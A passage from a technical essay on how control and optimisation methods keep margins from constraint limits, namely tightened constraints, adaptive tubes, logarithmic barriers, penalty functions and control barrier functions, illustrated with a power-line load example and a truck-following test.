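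Some designers accept a weaker margin instead. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) describes an earlier framework that applies the current error estimate to every step of the plan. Its designers deliberately ignored that the error grows, to make acceptable plans easier to find. On the drifting line, this would mean a margin of 0.02 three steps ahead, where the error could reach 0.035. The 2026 paper measures the model's prediction error at each step and sets a separate margin for each.

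Tightened constraints can also fail in a more ordinary way, by reducing performance. A fixed margin applies at all times, including the many mild days when a load of 1 would have done no harm. At the higher price, the operator gives up 1.0 in each of those periods as well. A margin large enough for the worst case can therefore reduce performance by far more than the accidents it prevents would have, particularly if the worst case is rare and the damage is small.

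The bound on the error can also be wrong. If an extreme heatwave lowers the true limit to 0.85, a load of 0.9 exceeds it by 0.05, the same excess that the pass-fail constraint allowed on the ordinary hot day. The proof is still valid, but it applies only when h overstates the true distance by at most 0.1, and here h overstates it by 0.15.

Methods that estimate the bound from data make this risk explicit. *Data-driven Koopman MPC using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes* (2025) considers all error distributions within some distance of the observed one. If the true distribution is farther away, the tightening may be too small, so the method guarantees recursive feasibility only with a stated probability.

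*Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) learns a set that should contain most disturbances. If the next disturbance falls inside the set, the controller is sure to find another plan. If 1% of disturbances fall outside and they are independent, the chance that 100 in a row stay inside is about 37%. After a disturbance outside the set, the proof no longer rules out a violation or a controller left without a plan, though neither is certain.

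### Margins that shrink as data arrive

If much of the error comes from an inaccurate model, a controller can start with a wide margin and narrow it as it learns. In *Adaptive Tube MPC* (Dey and Bhasin, 2026), the controller starts with a set of possible models. At each step, it discards those that are inconsistent with the latest observation, given a known bound on the disturbance. The set never grows, and as it shrinks, the controller tightens the constraints less.

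Suppose the operator doesn't know exactly how strongly the load responds to commands. A command to raise it by 0.2 actually raises it by 0.2b, where b lies between 0.8 and 1.2, plus a disturbance of at most 0.02 in either direction. The operator gives this command and the load rises by 0.23. The command must then account for between 0.21 and 0.25 of the rise, which puts b between 1.05 and 1.25. Since b is at most 1.2, it must lie between 1.05 and 1.2.

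For a later command of 0.1, the uncertainty about b initially required a margin of 0.02, measured from the middle of the range. It now requires only 0.0075. The disturbance still requires another 0.02, so the total margin falls from 0.04 to 0.0275. More data can't reduce the total below 0.02.

The learning relies on the assumed bound on the disturbance. If b were really 0.9 and the disturbance had been 0.05, the load would also have risen by 0.23. The controller would then have discarded the true value and could not recover it from later observations. Later data might rule out every remaining value and so reveal the mistake, but until then the controller's margins would be too small.

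Shrinking margins also complicate recursive feasibility. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (2026) separates two effects of learning. A smaller set of possible models only relaxes the constraints, so it can't make an acceptable plan unacceptable. But the controller also updates its best estimate of the model, and the old plan may produce a different predicted trajectory under the new estimate. In that case, recursive feasibility can't be proved by shifting the old plan forward. Dey and Bhasin's controller therefore keeps a robust backup method for cases where an update leaves it without a plan.

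These adaptive methods usually need an initial set of models that is certain to contain the true one. Lei and colleagues regard this as a critical limitation, because someone has to justify the set before the controller has run. They instead build the set from a finite amount of data. After an initial period, they can bound the distance between the estimated model and the true one with a chosen probability. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of observations, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

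Their controller adds small random signals to its actions to make the data informative, and these signals use up part of its range. The method still assumes a linear system with fixed parameters and a known bound on the disturbances. The formula for the distance also includes the size of the true parameters, so a designer would need an upper bound on that size.

The requirement that parameters stay fixed matters for a power line. If the margin for model error starts at 0.1 after 100 hourly observations and shrinks at this rate, it reaches 0.05 after 400 hours, or about 17 days. If those days were mild and the line responds differently in hot weather, the margin will have shrunk before the hot weather, when the operator needs it most.

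The data would not correct the error in the example either, because the adaptive methods learn how the system responds to actions but treat the limits as fixed, and the hot day lowers the limit. A controller with a perfect model of the line's response would keep only the 0.02 margin for disturbances and still plan a load of 0.98 on an afternoon when harm begins at 0.95.

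## Logarithmic barriers and other penalties

Tightening moves the limit inward, but inside the new limit the optimizer is as free as before. A logarithmic barrier removes this free region by adding a cost that keeps rising as the system nears the limit. If f(x) is a cost, the optimizer minimizes

f(x) − μ log h(x)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and the designer chooses the barrier weight μ, a positive number. The term −log h is about 0.7 when h is 0.5, 2.3 when h is 0.1 and 4.6 when h is 0.01, and it grows without bound as h falls to zero. The logarithm is undefined outside the safe set, and solvers treat the cost there as infinite.

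### Where the optimizer settles

The optimizer stops where a small move no longer lowers the total cost. Setting the derivative to zero gives

∇f(x) = (μ / h(x)) ∇h(x)

A pass-fail constraint leads to almost the same equation, ∇f(x) = λ∇h(x), where λ is the multiplier. The quantity μ/h(x) takes the multiplier's place, so we can call it the implied multiplier. It follows that

margin × implied multiplier = μ

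Under a pass-fail constraint, the product of the margin and the pressure on the limit is zero. With a barrier it stays at μ, so the margin shrinks as the pressure grows but never reaches zero.

Boyd and Vandenberghe illustrate the logarithmic barrier with a particle in a force field. The objective pulls the particle toward the limit, and the constraint pushes it back with a force inversely proportional to the remaining distance. If the pull becomes ten times as strong, the particle comes to rest a tenth as far from the limit.

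### The power line with a barrier weight of 0.1

To maximize px while keeping x below 1, the controller minimizes −px − μ log(1 − x). The derivative is zero when p = μ/(1 − x), so the margin 1 − x equals μ/p.

| Objective | Load | Margin | Loss compared with pass-fail | Position on the hot day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize x | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 inside the true limit |
| Maximize 10x | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.04 over the true limit |
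| Minimize (x − 0.5)² | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.007 | 0.535 inside the true limit |

At the lower price, the barrier gives the same load as a tightened constraint with a δ of 0.1. At the higher price, the tightened constraint keeps its margin of 0.1 and loses 1.0, while the barrier still loses 0.1 and keeps a margin of only 0.01. As the price rises, the barrier's loss stays the same and its margin shrinks, whereas tightening keeps the margin fixed and lets the loss grow.

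An operator could defend this, since withholding power costs customers more when power is valuable. But an overload damages the line equally at both prices. Electricity prices also tend to rise on hot afternoons, when people run air conditioners, so the barrier could leave the smallest margin when the true limit is lowest.

Raising μ to 0.5 would keep the line safe on the hot day at the higher price, with a load of 0.95. At the lower price, the same weight would cut the load to 0.5. The operator could instead make the weight proportional to the price, μ = 0.05p, but that would give a margin of 0.05 at every price, which is equivalent to tightening the constraint by 0.05.

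Changing the units of the objective affects the margin in the same way as changing the price. If an engineer switches to a currency worth a tenth as much, p rises from 1 to 10 and the margin falls from 0.1 to 0.01, although nothing about the line or its customers has changed. To keep the margin at 0.1, the engineer has to multiply μ by 10 as well.

With the half-load objective, the barrier moves the load from 0.5 to about 0.415, even though the limit does not bind. The new load is the solution of 2(0.5 − x) = 0.1/(1 − x) inside the safe set. The loss is small, at 0.007, and reducing the barrier weight μ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers it to about 0.0001, with a load of 0.490.

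*Relaxed Logarithmic Barrier Function Based Model Predictive Control of Linear Systems* (Feller and Ebenbauer, 2015) avoids this shift with "recentered" barriers, which have their lowest point at the system's target. One version subtracts a linear term with the same slope as the barrier at the target. On the line, the slope of −log(1 − x) at half load is 2, so the recentered barrier is −log(1 − x) − 2x, apart from a constant. The load then stays at exactly 0.5. With the objective px, the margin becomes μ/(p + 2μ), which is 0.083 at the lower price and 0.0098 at the higher one. The designer gives up a little margin and has to know the target in advance.

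### A bound on the loss

The loss of 0.1 at both prices is an instance of a general bound. Suppose there are m constraints h₁, …, hₘ, each with a logarithmic term of weight μ, and the problem is convex, meaning that the cost f is convex and every hᵢ is concave. Then the decision that minimizes the cost with the barrier added has a cost f at most mμ above that of the best decision in the safe set.

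*Interior-point methods* proves this using the implied multipliers. Let x_μ be the decision at which the optimizer settles, and let λᵢ = μ/hᵢ(x_μ). The condition for x_μ is also the condition for minimizing f(x) − Σ λᵢhᵢ(x), and in a convex problem that condition is sufficient. For any x in the safe set, each λᵢhᵢ(x) is at least zero, so

f(x) ≥ f(x) − Σ λᵢhᵢ(x) ≥ f(x_μ) − Σ λᵢhᵢ(x_μ) = f(x_μ) − mμ

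The last step holds because each product λᵢhᵢ(x_μ) equals μ. No safe decision can therefore beat x_μ by more than mμ.

The barrier weight μ is therefore the most that each constraint can add to the operator's loss, measured in the units of the objective. The bound is often loose, because constraints far from the solution add much less than μ. If the line also had a barrier at zero load, the bound at the lower price would rise to 0.2, but the actual loss would be 0.09.

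The budget also determines how a barrier divides margin among several limits. If one line carries power worth 1 per unit and a separate line carries power worth 10, a barrier with μ = 0.1 gives them margins of 0.1 and 0.01, for a total loss of 0.2. A tightened constraint could give both lines a margin of 0.018 for the same total loss. The barrier leaves more margin where each unit of margin loses less value, and no other decision with the same loss gives a higher product of the two margins. But if one error of 0.015 affects both lines, the equal margins keep both safe, while the barrier's smaller margin lets the more valuable line overload.

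### The central path

As μ changes, the optimizer's solution traces a curve that Boyd and Vandenberghe call the central path. In the power line example with a price of 1, the path runs from a load of zero when μ is 1 to a load of 1 as μ approaches zero. With the half-load objective, it ends at a load of 0.5. In general, the path of a convex problem ends at a solution of the original pass-fail problem.

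Most software that uses logarithmic barriers follows this path to its end. An interior-point solver starts with a large μ, finds the minimum, reduces μ, and searches again from that minimum. Boyd and Vandenberghe suggest dividing μ by about 10 or 20 each time and stopping once mμ is below the required accuracy. The solver reduces μ gradually because, with a tiny μ from the start, the cost would curve so sharply near the limit that Newton's method would work poorly.

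The solver therefore returns to the edge. If μ starts at 0.1 and is divided by 10 five times, it reaches 10⁻⁶, and the load at a price of 1 is then 0.999999. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare likewise describe interior-point methods as producing a sequence of allowed points whose limit is the solution. The word "interior" describes only the route, not where the solver finishes. Choosing a solver because its manual mentions logarithmic barriers gives an engineer no useful margin.

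Boyd and Vandenberghe state in their chapter that the central path matters only because it leads to a solution. Control researchers today often take the same view. In *Safe Optimal Control using Log Barrier Constrained iLQR*, Abhijeet and Chakravorty (2026) plan the motion of a system whose states and controls have upper and lower bounds. They begin with large barrier weights and shrink them toward zero to recover the constrained optimum. If a reduction is so abrupt that the search fails, their algorithm restores the previous weights and tries a smaller reduction.

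They also find that the feedback on a control fades to zero when the control reaches its bound. They present this as an advantage because the controller then respects the bound. The control also stops correcting errors at that point, whereas the tube methods of the previous section reserve part of the control range for corrections.

To keep a margin, the designer has to stop at a chosen μ and use the result. In *Logarithmic Barrier Functions for Practically Safe Extremum Seeking Control*, Wang, McNamee and Nili Ahmadabadi (2026) add −μ log h, with μ fixed, to the measured objective of a controller that has no formula for that objective. The controller oscillates its settings slightly and rapidly, infers from the response which direction lowers the objective, and moves that way. They prove that, for any fixed μ and any set of starting points away from the edge, sufficiently small and fast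 oscillations keep h above zero at all times.

For an idealized version that knows the slope of the cost exactly, Wang and colleagues also derive a guaranteed margin along the whole path:

h ≥ μm² / (8 M_J M_h)

In this formula, m is the smallest slope of h on the edge (no longer the number of constraints), and M_J and M_h are the largest slopes of the objective and of h near the edge. For the half-load objective with μ = 0.1, all three can be set to 1, so the guaranteed margin is 0.0125. If the objective were ten times as steep, the guaranteed margin would fall to 0.00125. The method assumes a quadratic objective with its minimum inside the safe set, so it does not cover the objective px, but its guaranteed margin depends on μ and the objective's steepness in the same way as μ/p.

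### How the constraint function is written

A pass-fail constraint depends only on the sign of h, but a barrier depends on the value of h everywhere, so two choices of h that define the same safe set can produce different penalties.

Changing the units of h doesn't move the minimum, because it only adds a constant to the logarithm. For example, log(100(1 − x)) equals log 100 + log(1 − x). This is an advantage over a tightened constraint, where the designer has to rescale δ whenever the units change.

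Squaring h has the same effect as doubling μ, because log h² = 2 log h. On the line, the load falls from 0.9 to 0.8 at the lower price and from 0.99 to 0.98 at the higher price, so the margin 1 − x doubles in both cases. The safe set stays the same, provided the engineer still excludes points where h is negative. Including the same constraint twice, as can happen when two teams merge their models, also doubles the margin.

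Boyd and Vandenberghe's more general theory accounts for this by assigning each logarithm a degree, which is 1 for log h and 2 for log h². The bound on the loss becomes μ times the sum of the degrees, so squaring one constraint function raises the bound by μ.

Many other ways of rewriting h matter less than squaring it. For loads of zero or more, 1 − x² describes the same safe set as 1 − x. Using it raises the load at the lower price from 0.900 to 0.905 and makes almost no difference at the higher price. Near the limit, 1 − x² is close to 2(1 − x), which is only a change of units, whereas the square of 1 − x flattens out. The change has more effect far from the limit, where the load under the half-load objective settles at 0.445 instead of 0.415. A designer who reports a barrier weight therefore also has to report the exact formula for h.

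### Starting outside the limit

A barrier method needs a starting point strictly inside the safe set. Abhijeet and Chakravorty assume they are given a starting plan that satisfies every constraint, and they acknowledge that finding one can be hard. Boyd and Vandenberghe describe a preliminary search, known as phase I, that ignores the objective. It introduces an allowance s, requires each constraint to hold to within s, and minimizes s. If s falls below zero, the current point is strictly inside the safe set. If the lowest possible s is above zero, no point satisfies every constraint.

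If a line is already carrying 1.2, the software can run this search before applying the barrier. An undefined penalty is more serious in a controller that has to act every few seconds. Feller and Ebenbauer note that disturbances, faulty sensor readings or estimation errors can give a predictive controller a problem it can't solve, and that its algorithm may then crash completely. A false reading of 1.02 is enough to make log(1 − x) undefined. This is one reason designers use penalties that stay finite at the limit.

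### Penalties that stay finite

A finite penalty gives every decision a value, including unsafe ones, but a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty. The table shows the optimizer's solution under several penalties if the line can physically carry at most 1.25.

| Term added to the cost −px | Load at p = 1 | Load at p = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic barrier, μ = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Weighted sum, 5x | 0 | 1.25 |
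| Exact penalty, 5 · max(0, x − 1) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Quadratic penalty, 50 · max(0, x − 1)² | 1.01 | 1.1 |
| Relaxed barrier, quadratic extension | 0.9 | 1.15 |
| Relaxed barrier, exponential extension | 0.9 | 1.03 |

A weighted sum adds the constrained quantity itself to the cost, multiplied by a fixed coefficient c. On the line, the cost becomes (c − p)x, and no value of c makes the controller choose a load of 1. If c is above p, the controller shuts the line down. If c is below p, it overloads the line as far as the equipment allows. If c equals p, every load has the same cost.

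An exact penalty applies only to violations. With the term c · max(0, x − 1), loads up to 1 incur no penalty, and each unit beyond 1 adds p to the reward and c to the penalty. If c exceeds p, the optimizer stays at 1, and if c is smaller, it leaves the safe set. The penalty is called "exact" because a finite coefficient, as long as it exceeds the multiplier, reproduces the pass-fail solution, including its margin of zero.

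Squaring the violation makes the penalty smooth, but its slope is then zero at the limit, so the optimizer always overshoots by p/(2c), where p is the objective's gain per unit of overshoot and c is the penalty coefficient. The overshoot is proportional to p, while the margin left by a logarithmic barrier is inversely proportional to p.

A relaxed barrier follows the logarithm down to a small value of h, here called r, and then continues as a function that stays finite at the limit and beyond. With the quadratic extension that Feller and Ebenbauer describe, the barrier is

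B(h) = −log h, if h > r

B(h) = ½[((h − 2r)/r)² − 1] − log r, if h ≤ r

The two parts have the same value and slope at h = r. They also proposed an exponential extension, exp(1 − h/r) − 1 − log r, which rises much faster outside the safe set and so discourages large violations.

The table uses an r of 0.05. At the lower price, the margin of 0.1 is larger than r, so the relaxation makes no difference. At the higher price, the ordinary barrier would settle at a margin of 0.01, which is smaller than r, so the relaxation applies. The quadratic extension lets the load rise to 1.15, and the exponential one to 1.03. With an r of 0.01, both would settle at a load of 0.99, like the ordinary barrier, but at a price of 100 the load would still exceed the limit.

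Relaxation gives up the strict guarantee that the constraints hold, but Feller and Ebenbauer recover it for some starting states. In their setting, every term in the cost of a plan is at least zero, so no single term can exceed the total. If the total is lower than the penalty for being on the edge of the allowed region, the plan can't touch the edge at any step. They show that the total never rises from one step to the next, so the same argument applies at every later step. As r approaches zero, the penalty at the edge grows, and the guarantee extends to nearly every state that the ordinary barrier could handle.

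They also show how to keep violations within a tolerance chosen in advance, again for certain starting states. The guarantee of strict satisfaction assumes that the system follows a known linear model exactly, so it doesn't cover the disturbances and sensor errors that motivate the relaxation.

### Fixed weights in deep learning

Engineers who train neural networks often handle safety or fairness requirements with weighted sums. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien argue in *Position* (2025, revised 2026) that this is usually the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. They exempt classical methods that penalize only violations, and they do not discuss logarithmic barriers, but their objections are a useful test for barriers too.

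They first object that the right coefficient may not exist. Their example is to minimize cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. Since cos x falls as x rises, the best allowed point is where sin x = ε. The weighted sum, cos x + c sin x, curves downward throughout the interval, so its minimum is always at one of the ends. It equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the optimizer goes to π/2 and violates the constraint. If c is above 1, it goes to 0 and gives up more of the objective than the constraint requires. At c = 1 the two ends tie, so no fixed coefficient selects the point where sin x = ε.

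This objection doesn't apply to a logarithmic barrier if μ is small enough. For example, when ε = 0.5, the best allowed value of cos x is 0.866. A barrier with μ = 0.01 gives a solution at sin x = 0.482, where cos x is 0.876. This works because the barrier's implied weight rises as x nears the limit, while the weight in a sum is the same everywhere.

With a μ of 0.1, however, the barrier solution is also x = 0, and the loss is 0.134. This exceeds the mμ bound of 0.1, which no longer applies because the problem isn't convex. Even with the smaller weight, x = 0 remains a local minimum, so a solver that starts there may never find the better point.

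Another objection is that penalties are hard to tune. A coefficient sets a trade-off between the objective and the constraint, but engineers can't tell in advance what constraint level it will produce. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small image classifier that was supposed to keep at most 50% of its weights active. They needed seven complete training runs to find a suitable coefficient, and the final network still had 50.5% active, within their tolerance of one percentage point.

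In another test, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. The test covered 20 coefficients across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between 50% and 54%, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. According to the paper, a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well have found a coefficient that worked.

Their alternative adjusts the coefficient during training, raising it while the constraint is violated and lowering it when the constraint is met with a margin. This Lagrangian method reached 70% with 15 of the 20 adjustment speeds they tried, and its coefficient settled at 1.83. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the nearest fixed coefficient. The adjustment added about 5% to the training time in this test and under 2% in the image task.

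Barriers are also hard to tune. An operator who wants a margin of 0.05 has to set μ = 0.05λ, but usually doesn't know the multiplier λ until after solving the problem. A poor choice of μ still keeps h above zero and changes only the margin and the loss, whereas a poorly chosen weight in a sum can break the stated requirement. In convex problems, the operator also knows beforehand that the loss is at most mμ.

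The Lagrangian method does not help with margins. On the power line, the coefficient would rise whenever the load exceeded 1 and fall whenever it was lower, so the only equilibrium is a load of 1 with a coefficient of p. Without damping, the load would oscillate around 1, repeatedly exceeding the limit. In these experiments, satisfying the constraint by more than required counts as a failure because it reduces accuracy, but a designer worried about errors in the limit might welcome the excess.

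### What a fixed weight hides

Ramirez and colleagues consider the loss of accountability more fundamental than either of these problems. A weighted sum drops the stated level that makes a constraint easy to check. An engineer who lowers the coefficient relaxes the requirement, but the change looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a classifier that should have no fairness gap. Its developers could accept a small gap in exchange for accuracy and then report only the accuracy.

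This objection doesn't apply to the limit in a logarithmic barrier, because the formula includes the requirement that h be above zero. An auditor can check a load of 0.97 as easily as before. A finite barrier penalty also means that some margin exists, and with further assumptions one can prove how much.

It does apply to the margin. Lowering μ from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the line's margin at the lower price from 0.1 to 0.01, and every check on the limit still passes. The same change is visible with a tightened constraint, because someone has to rewrite δ. Relaxed barriers are weaker still, since changing r or μ can allow violations of the limit itself.

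Ramirez and colleagues also present arguments for penalties. Weighted sums work with standard training software and often give acceptable results after moderate tuning. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, particularly when engineers estimate the constraint from small random batches of data. They reply that Lagrangian methods keep most of the same software. They also argue that a penalized problem is just as noisy and non-convex, and that using one only moves the difficulty into choosing the coefficient.

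Another counterargument is that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data. Defenders of constraints reply that penalties don't solve this problem either. That is true of a weighted sum, but it is a weaker defence of methods that finish exactly at the required level. A classifier tuned to an average of 70.00% on its training data has no slack, so even a slight drop on new data puts it below the requirement. A barrier would leave some slack, though perhaps not enough.

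They also concede that a penalty may describe the problem better when the quantity is a preference with no clear threshold. This is often true of distance inside a safety limit. Few operators could say why a margin of 0.06 is acceptable and 0.05 is not, even if they agree that 0.05 is worse. On this reasoning, a hard limit with a penalty for approaching it suits the power line well, but the penalty has to reflect the damage from an overload. The logarithmic barrier's penalty depends only on h and μ, and the operator can set μ without knowing what that damage would be.

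## Control barrier functions and decay rates

A logarithmic barrier adds a penalty for being close to the limit. A control barrier function instead restricts how fast the system may approach the limit, allowing less speed as the remaining distance shrinks. Engineers use it for moving systems such as cars and robots. To apply it to the power line, suppose the controller chooses u, the rate at which the load x changes, instead of setting x directly, so that dx/dt = u.

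### The condition and its proof

The controller has to keep h from falling too quickly:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The decay rate γ is a positive constant. If γ is 1, h may fall by at most 0.5 per unit of time when h is 0.5, and by at most 0.1 when h is 0.1. At the edge, where h is 0, it may not fall at all.

To see what this guarantees, multiply h by e^(γt) and differentiate:

d/dt [e^(γt) h(t)] = e^(γt) (dh/dt + γh) ≥ 0

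The product in brackets therefore never drops below its starting value, h(0). Dividing by e^(γt) gives

h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−γt)

If the system starts inside the safe set, the right-hand side is never negative, so the system never leaves.

A constraint function h is a control barrier function if every state in the safe set has at least one available action that meets the condition. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2015) generalizes the speed limit by replacing γh with any suitably smooth function of h that is zero at the edge and increases with h. The proof relies on Nagumo's theorem, which implies that a system stays in the safe set if it is never moving outward at the edge.

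Earlier, stricter versions of the condition did not let h fall anywhere. On the power line, that would stop the controller from raising the load even from 0.2 to 0.3. Letting h fall at a limited rate keeps the system from crossing the edge of the safe set but still allows it to move closer to that edge.

### The safety filter

Engineers usually add the condition to an existing controller. The controller proposes an action, and a safety filter changes it as little as possible. For a broad class of systems, the rate of change of h has the form r(x) + b(x)u, where r is the part the controller can't influence and b is the effect of the action. The filter then solves

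minimize (u − u₀)² subject to r(x) + b(x)u ≥ −γh(x)

where u₀ is the proposed action. This is a quadratic program, an optimization problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints, which computers can solve quickly enough to repeat many times per second.

With a single constraint and no limits on u, the solution is a short formula, which Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) derive for any number of inputs in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*. If the proposal meets the condition, the filter does not change it. Otherwise, for a single input, the filter calculates the shortfall s = −(r + bu₀ + γh) and adds s/b to the proposal, so that it meets the condition exactly.

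On the line, h = 1 − x, so r is 0 and b is −1. The filter outputs the smaller of the proposed rate and γ(1 − x). If the load is 0.8, γ is 1 and the controller proposes raising the load at a rate of 0.5, the filter reduces the rate to 0.2.

The same program can include a performance goal. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) does this for adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. A cruise controller has a target speed and must keep a safe distance from the car ahead. The program treats the distance as a strict constraint but allows a shortfall in speed, so the car slows down behind slower traffic and speeds up again once the lane is clear.

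### Barriers that blow up and barriers that vanish

Ames and colleagues introduced two classes of barrier. Reciprocal barriers grow without bound at the edge of the safe set, as −log h does. Zeroing barriers, such as h itself, fall to zero there.

Inside the safe set, a logarithmic barrier can limit how fast h decreases in the same way as a control barrier function. Let B = −log h, and require that B rise no faster than γ. Since dB/dt = −(dh/dt)/h, this gives the control barrier function condition, dh/dt ≥ −γh. The logarithm no longer adds to the cost, so it does not push the system away from the boundary as it did in the previous section.

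Logarithmic barriers and control barrier functions differ at the edge of the safe set and beyond it. For the false reading of 1.02 that left the logarithm undefined, h is −0.02, and the filter lowers the load. Xu and colleagues show that a zeroing barrier that is also valid somewhat outside the safe set draws the system back toward it. If the line starts at 1.2 with γ = 1, the excess shrinks at least as fast as 0.2e^(−t), so it is at most 0.01 after three units of time.

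### The power line at a limited rate

Suppose the load starts at zero and the controller always proposes to raise it faster than the filter allows. With γ = 1, the load changes at a rate of 1 − x, so

x(t) = 1 − e^(−t)

The load passes the hot-day limit of 0.95 when e^(−t) = 0.05, at t ≈ 3.0, and then keeps rising toward 1.

| Decay rate γ | Time to reach 0.9 | Time to reach 0.95 | Load approached in the end |
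|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23 | 30 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 1 |

The decay rate changes how long the line takes to reach a given load, but not the final load. The extra time from a slower approach could still be useful. If a temperature sensor reports the heat after two units of time, a controller with γ = 1 has the line at a load of 0.86 and can still stop safely, while one with γ = 10 passed the true limit long before. A slow approach also leaves some margin if the operation ends early, but this margin shrinks to almost nothing for a line that runs all afternoon.

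With the half-load objective, the load settles at exactly 0.5 whether γ is 1 or 0.5, which is a better result than the logarithmic barrier gave. A controller that descends the slope of (x − 0.5)² proposes a rate of 1 − 2x, which never exceeds 1 − x for loads of zero or more, so with γ = 1 the filter never intervenes. With γ = 0.5, the filter slows the line down until the load reaches one third, then stops intervening.

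### Why the decay rate leaves the resting point at the edge

At rest, dh/dt is zero, so the condition becomes 0 ≥ −γh. For any positive γ, this is the same as h ≥ 0, the original pass-fail constraint.

A theorem extends this to general optimization problems. Allibhoy and Cortés (2022), in *Control Barrier Function Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*, treat the search for the best decision as a system that changes over time. Without constraints, the decision moves continuously in the direction that lowers the objective function fastest. They add a control barrier filter that changes this motion as little as possible, and call the result the safe gradient flow.

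They prove that, for every positive decay rate, the flow's resting points in the safe set are exactly the critical points of the constrained problem, as long as the constraints meet a standard regularity condition. Critical points satisfy the first-order conditions for an optimum, including the rule that the multiplier times the margin is zero. These points include every local optimum and sometimes other points.

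For the objective px, the unfiltered load would rise at rate p. The filter subtracts max(0, p − γ(1 − x)) from that rate. Starting from zero with γ = 1, the load follows the same path at both prices, because the speed limit never exceeds 1. As the load approaches 1, the filter's correction approaches p, which is also the multiplier. Allibhoy and Cortés prove more generally that the correction at equilibrium gives the multipliers of the constrained problem.

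As the decay rate γ grows, the flow approaches the projected gradient flow, which is unaffected by a limit until it reaches it and then loses only the part of its motion that would cross it. A very high γ therefore acts much like a pass-fail constraint on the motion, while lower values make the slowdown more gradual. Because the flow never leaves the safe set, an engineer can stop it at any time and still have an allowed decision.

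The resting point also depends much less on how the engineer writes h. Squaring h doubled the margin under a logarithmic barrier. With a control barrier function, the condition on h² is 2h · dh/dt ≥ −γh², which simplifies to dh/dt ≥ −(γ/2)h inside the safe set. Squaring therefore halves the speed limit, but the load still approaches 1. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) cites a paper by Chen, Mestres and colleagues whose title states, more generally, that the choice of control barrier function affects neither the resting points nor their stability.

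### What does move the resting point

To keep the system away from the edge, the designer can add a positive constant σ to the condition (no longer the standard deviation of an error):

dh/dt ≥ −γh + σ

At rest, this condition requires h ≥ σ/γ. With γ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the load settles at 0.9. The right-hand side equals −γ(h − σ/γ), so the condition is a tightened constraint with δ = σ/γ, and the operator loses pσ/γ. The decay rate γ now affects the resting point because it determines how much margin a given σ provides. Doubling γ to make the line respond faster halves the margin unless σ also doubles.

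Designers usually add σ to deal with disturbances, not errors in the limit. Suppose changes in demand push the load up at a rate of σ, and the filter doesn't allow for this. The real system then satisfies only

dh/dt ≥ −γh − σ

and h can fall to −σ/γ. With a σ of 0.05 and γ = 1, the line settles at a load of 1.05. The guarantee has weakened but not disappeared, since h can't fall any lower. This property is called input-to-state safety: a bounded disturbance produces a bounded violation, and a smaller disturbance produces a smaller one.

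If the filter compensates by σ and the actual disturbance is at most w, the lowest h at rest is (σ − w)/γ. The following table is for a constant disturbance and a controller that always tries to increase the load.

| Decay rate γ | Compensation σ | Disturbance w | Final load | Position on the hot day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 over the true limit |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.10 over |
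| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 over |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | at the true limit |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | at the true limit |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.95 | at the true limit |

As with tightened constraints, the operator has to add the error in the limit to the disturbance, so σ must be at least w + 0.05γ.

*Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty* (Alan, Molnar and colleagues, 2023) turns this calculation into a general method. It defines H = h − h*, where h* is the level that the system can guarantee given the compensation and the disturbance. The value of h* shows how far outside the safe set the system might go if it is negative, and how much of the safe set the filter gives up if it is positive.

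They illustrate this with a simulated pendulum balancing upright while an unknown sideways force of up to 2 newtons pushes on it. The pendulum stayed in the safe set when the filter compensated using the correct bound. It left the safe set when the filter assumed half that bound, and stayed in a smaller region than necessary when the filter assumed twice the bound.

Compensation can vary. Alan and colleagues list methods that reduce it when the system is away from the edge, estimate the disturbance while the system runs, or calculate it from recorded data. These can recover some performance, but each relies on its own assumption, such as a bound on the estimation error.

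A filter can handle a changing limit if the model includes the change. Suppose the rating L(t) falls at a rate of 0.05 and h = L(t) − x. With γ = 1, the condition becomes u ≤ h − 0.05. A line at its limit must then reduce its load at a rate of 0.05, which keeps it at the limit as the rating falls.

### Disturbances in a real truck

Alan, Taylor and colleagues tested a safety filter on a full-size truck without a trailer. The truck had to follow another vehicle through hard braking. Here h was the gap between the vehicles minus a required distance that depended on both speeds. To make the tests repeatable, the researchers sent the truck a recorded braking profile and measured safety against that recording.

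In simulation, the ordinary cruise controller let the gap fall below the required distance, and adding the filter prevented this. On the real truck, the controller consistently violated the requirement even with the filter. The engine and brakes responded later than the model assumed, so the actual acceleration differed from the commanded one by up to about 4 m/s².

The researchers treated this difference as a disturbance of at most 4.5 m/s² and added compensation. They tried nine settings with three runs each. Five settings kept h above zero, and the table gives four of them. The extra following distance is measured before the braking event, when the vehicles were travelling at 16 m/s with a target gap of 25 metres.

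| Compensation | Lowest h guaranteed | Lowest h observed | Extra following distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong at every distance | −40.5 m | 22.1 m | 25.4 m |
| Weaker at every distance | −202.5 m | 1.0 m | 4.7 m |
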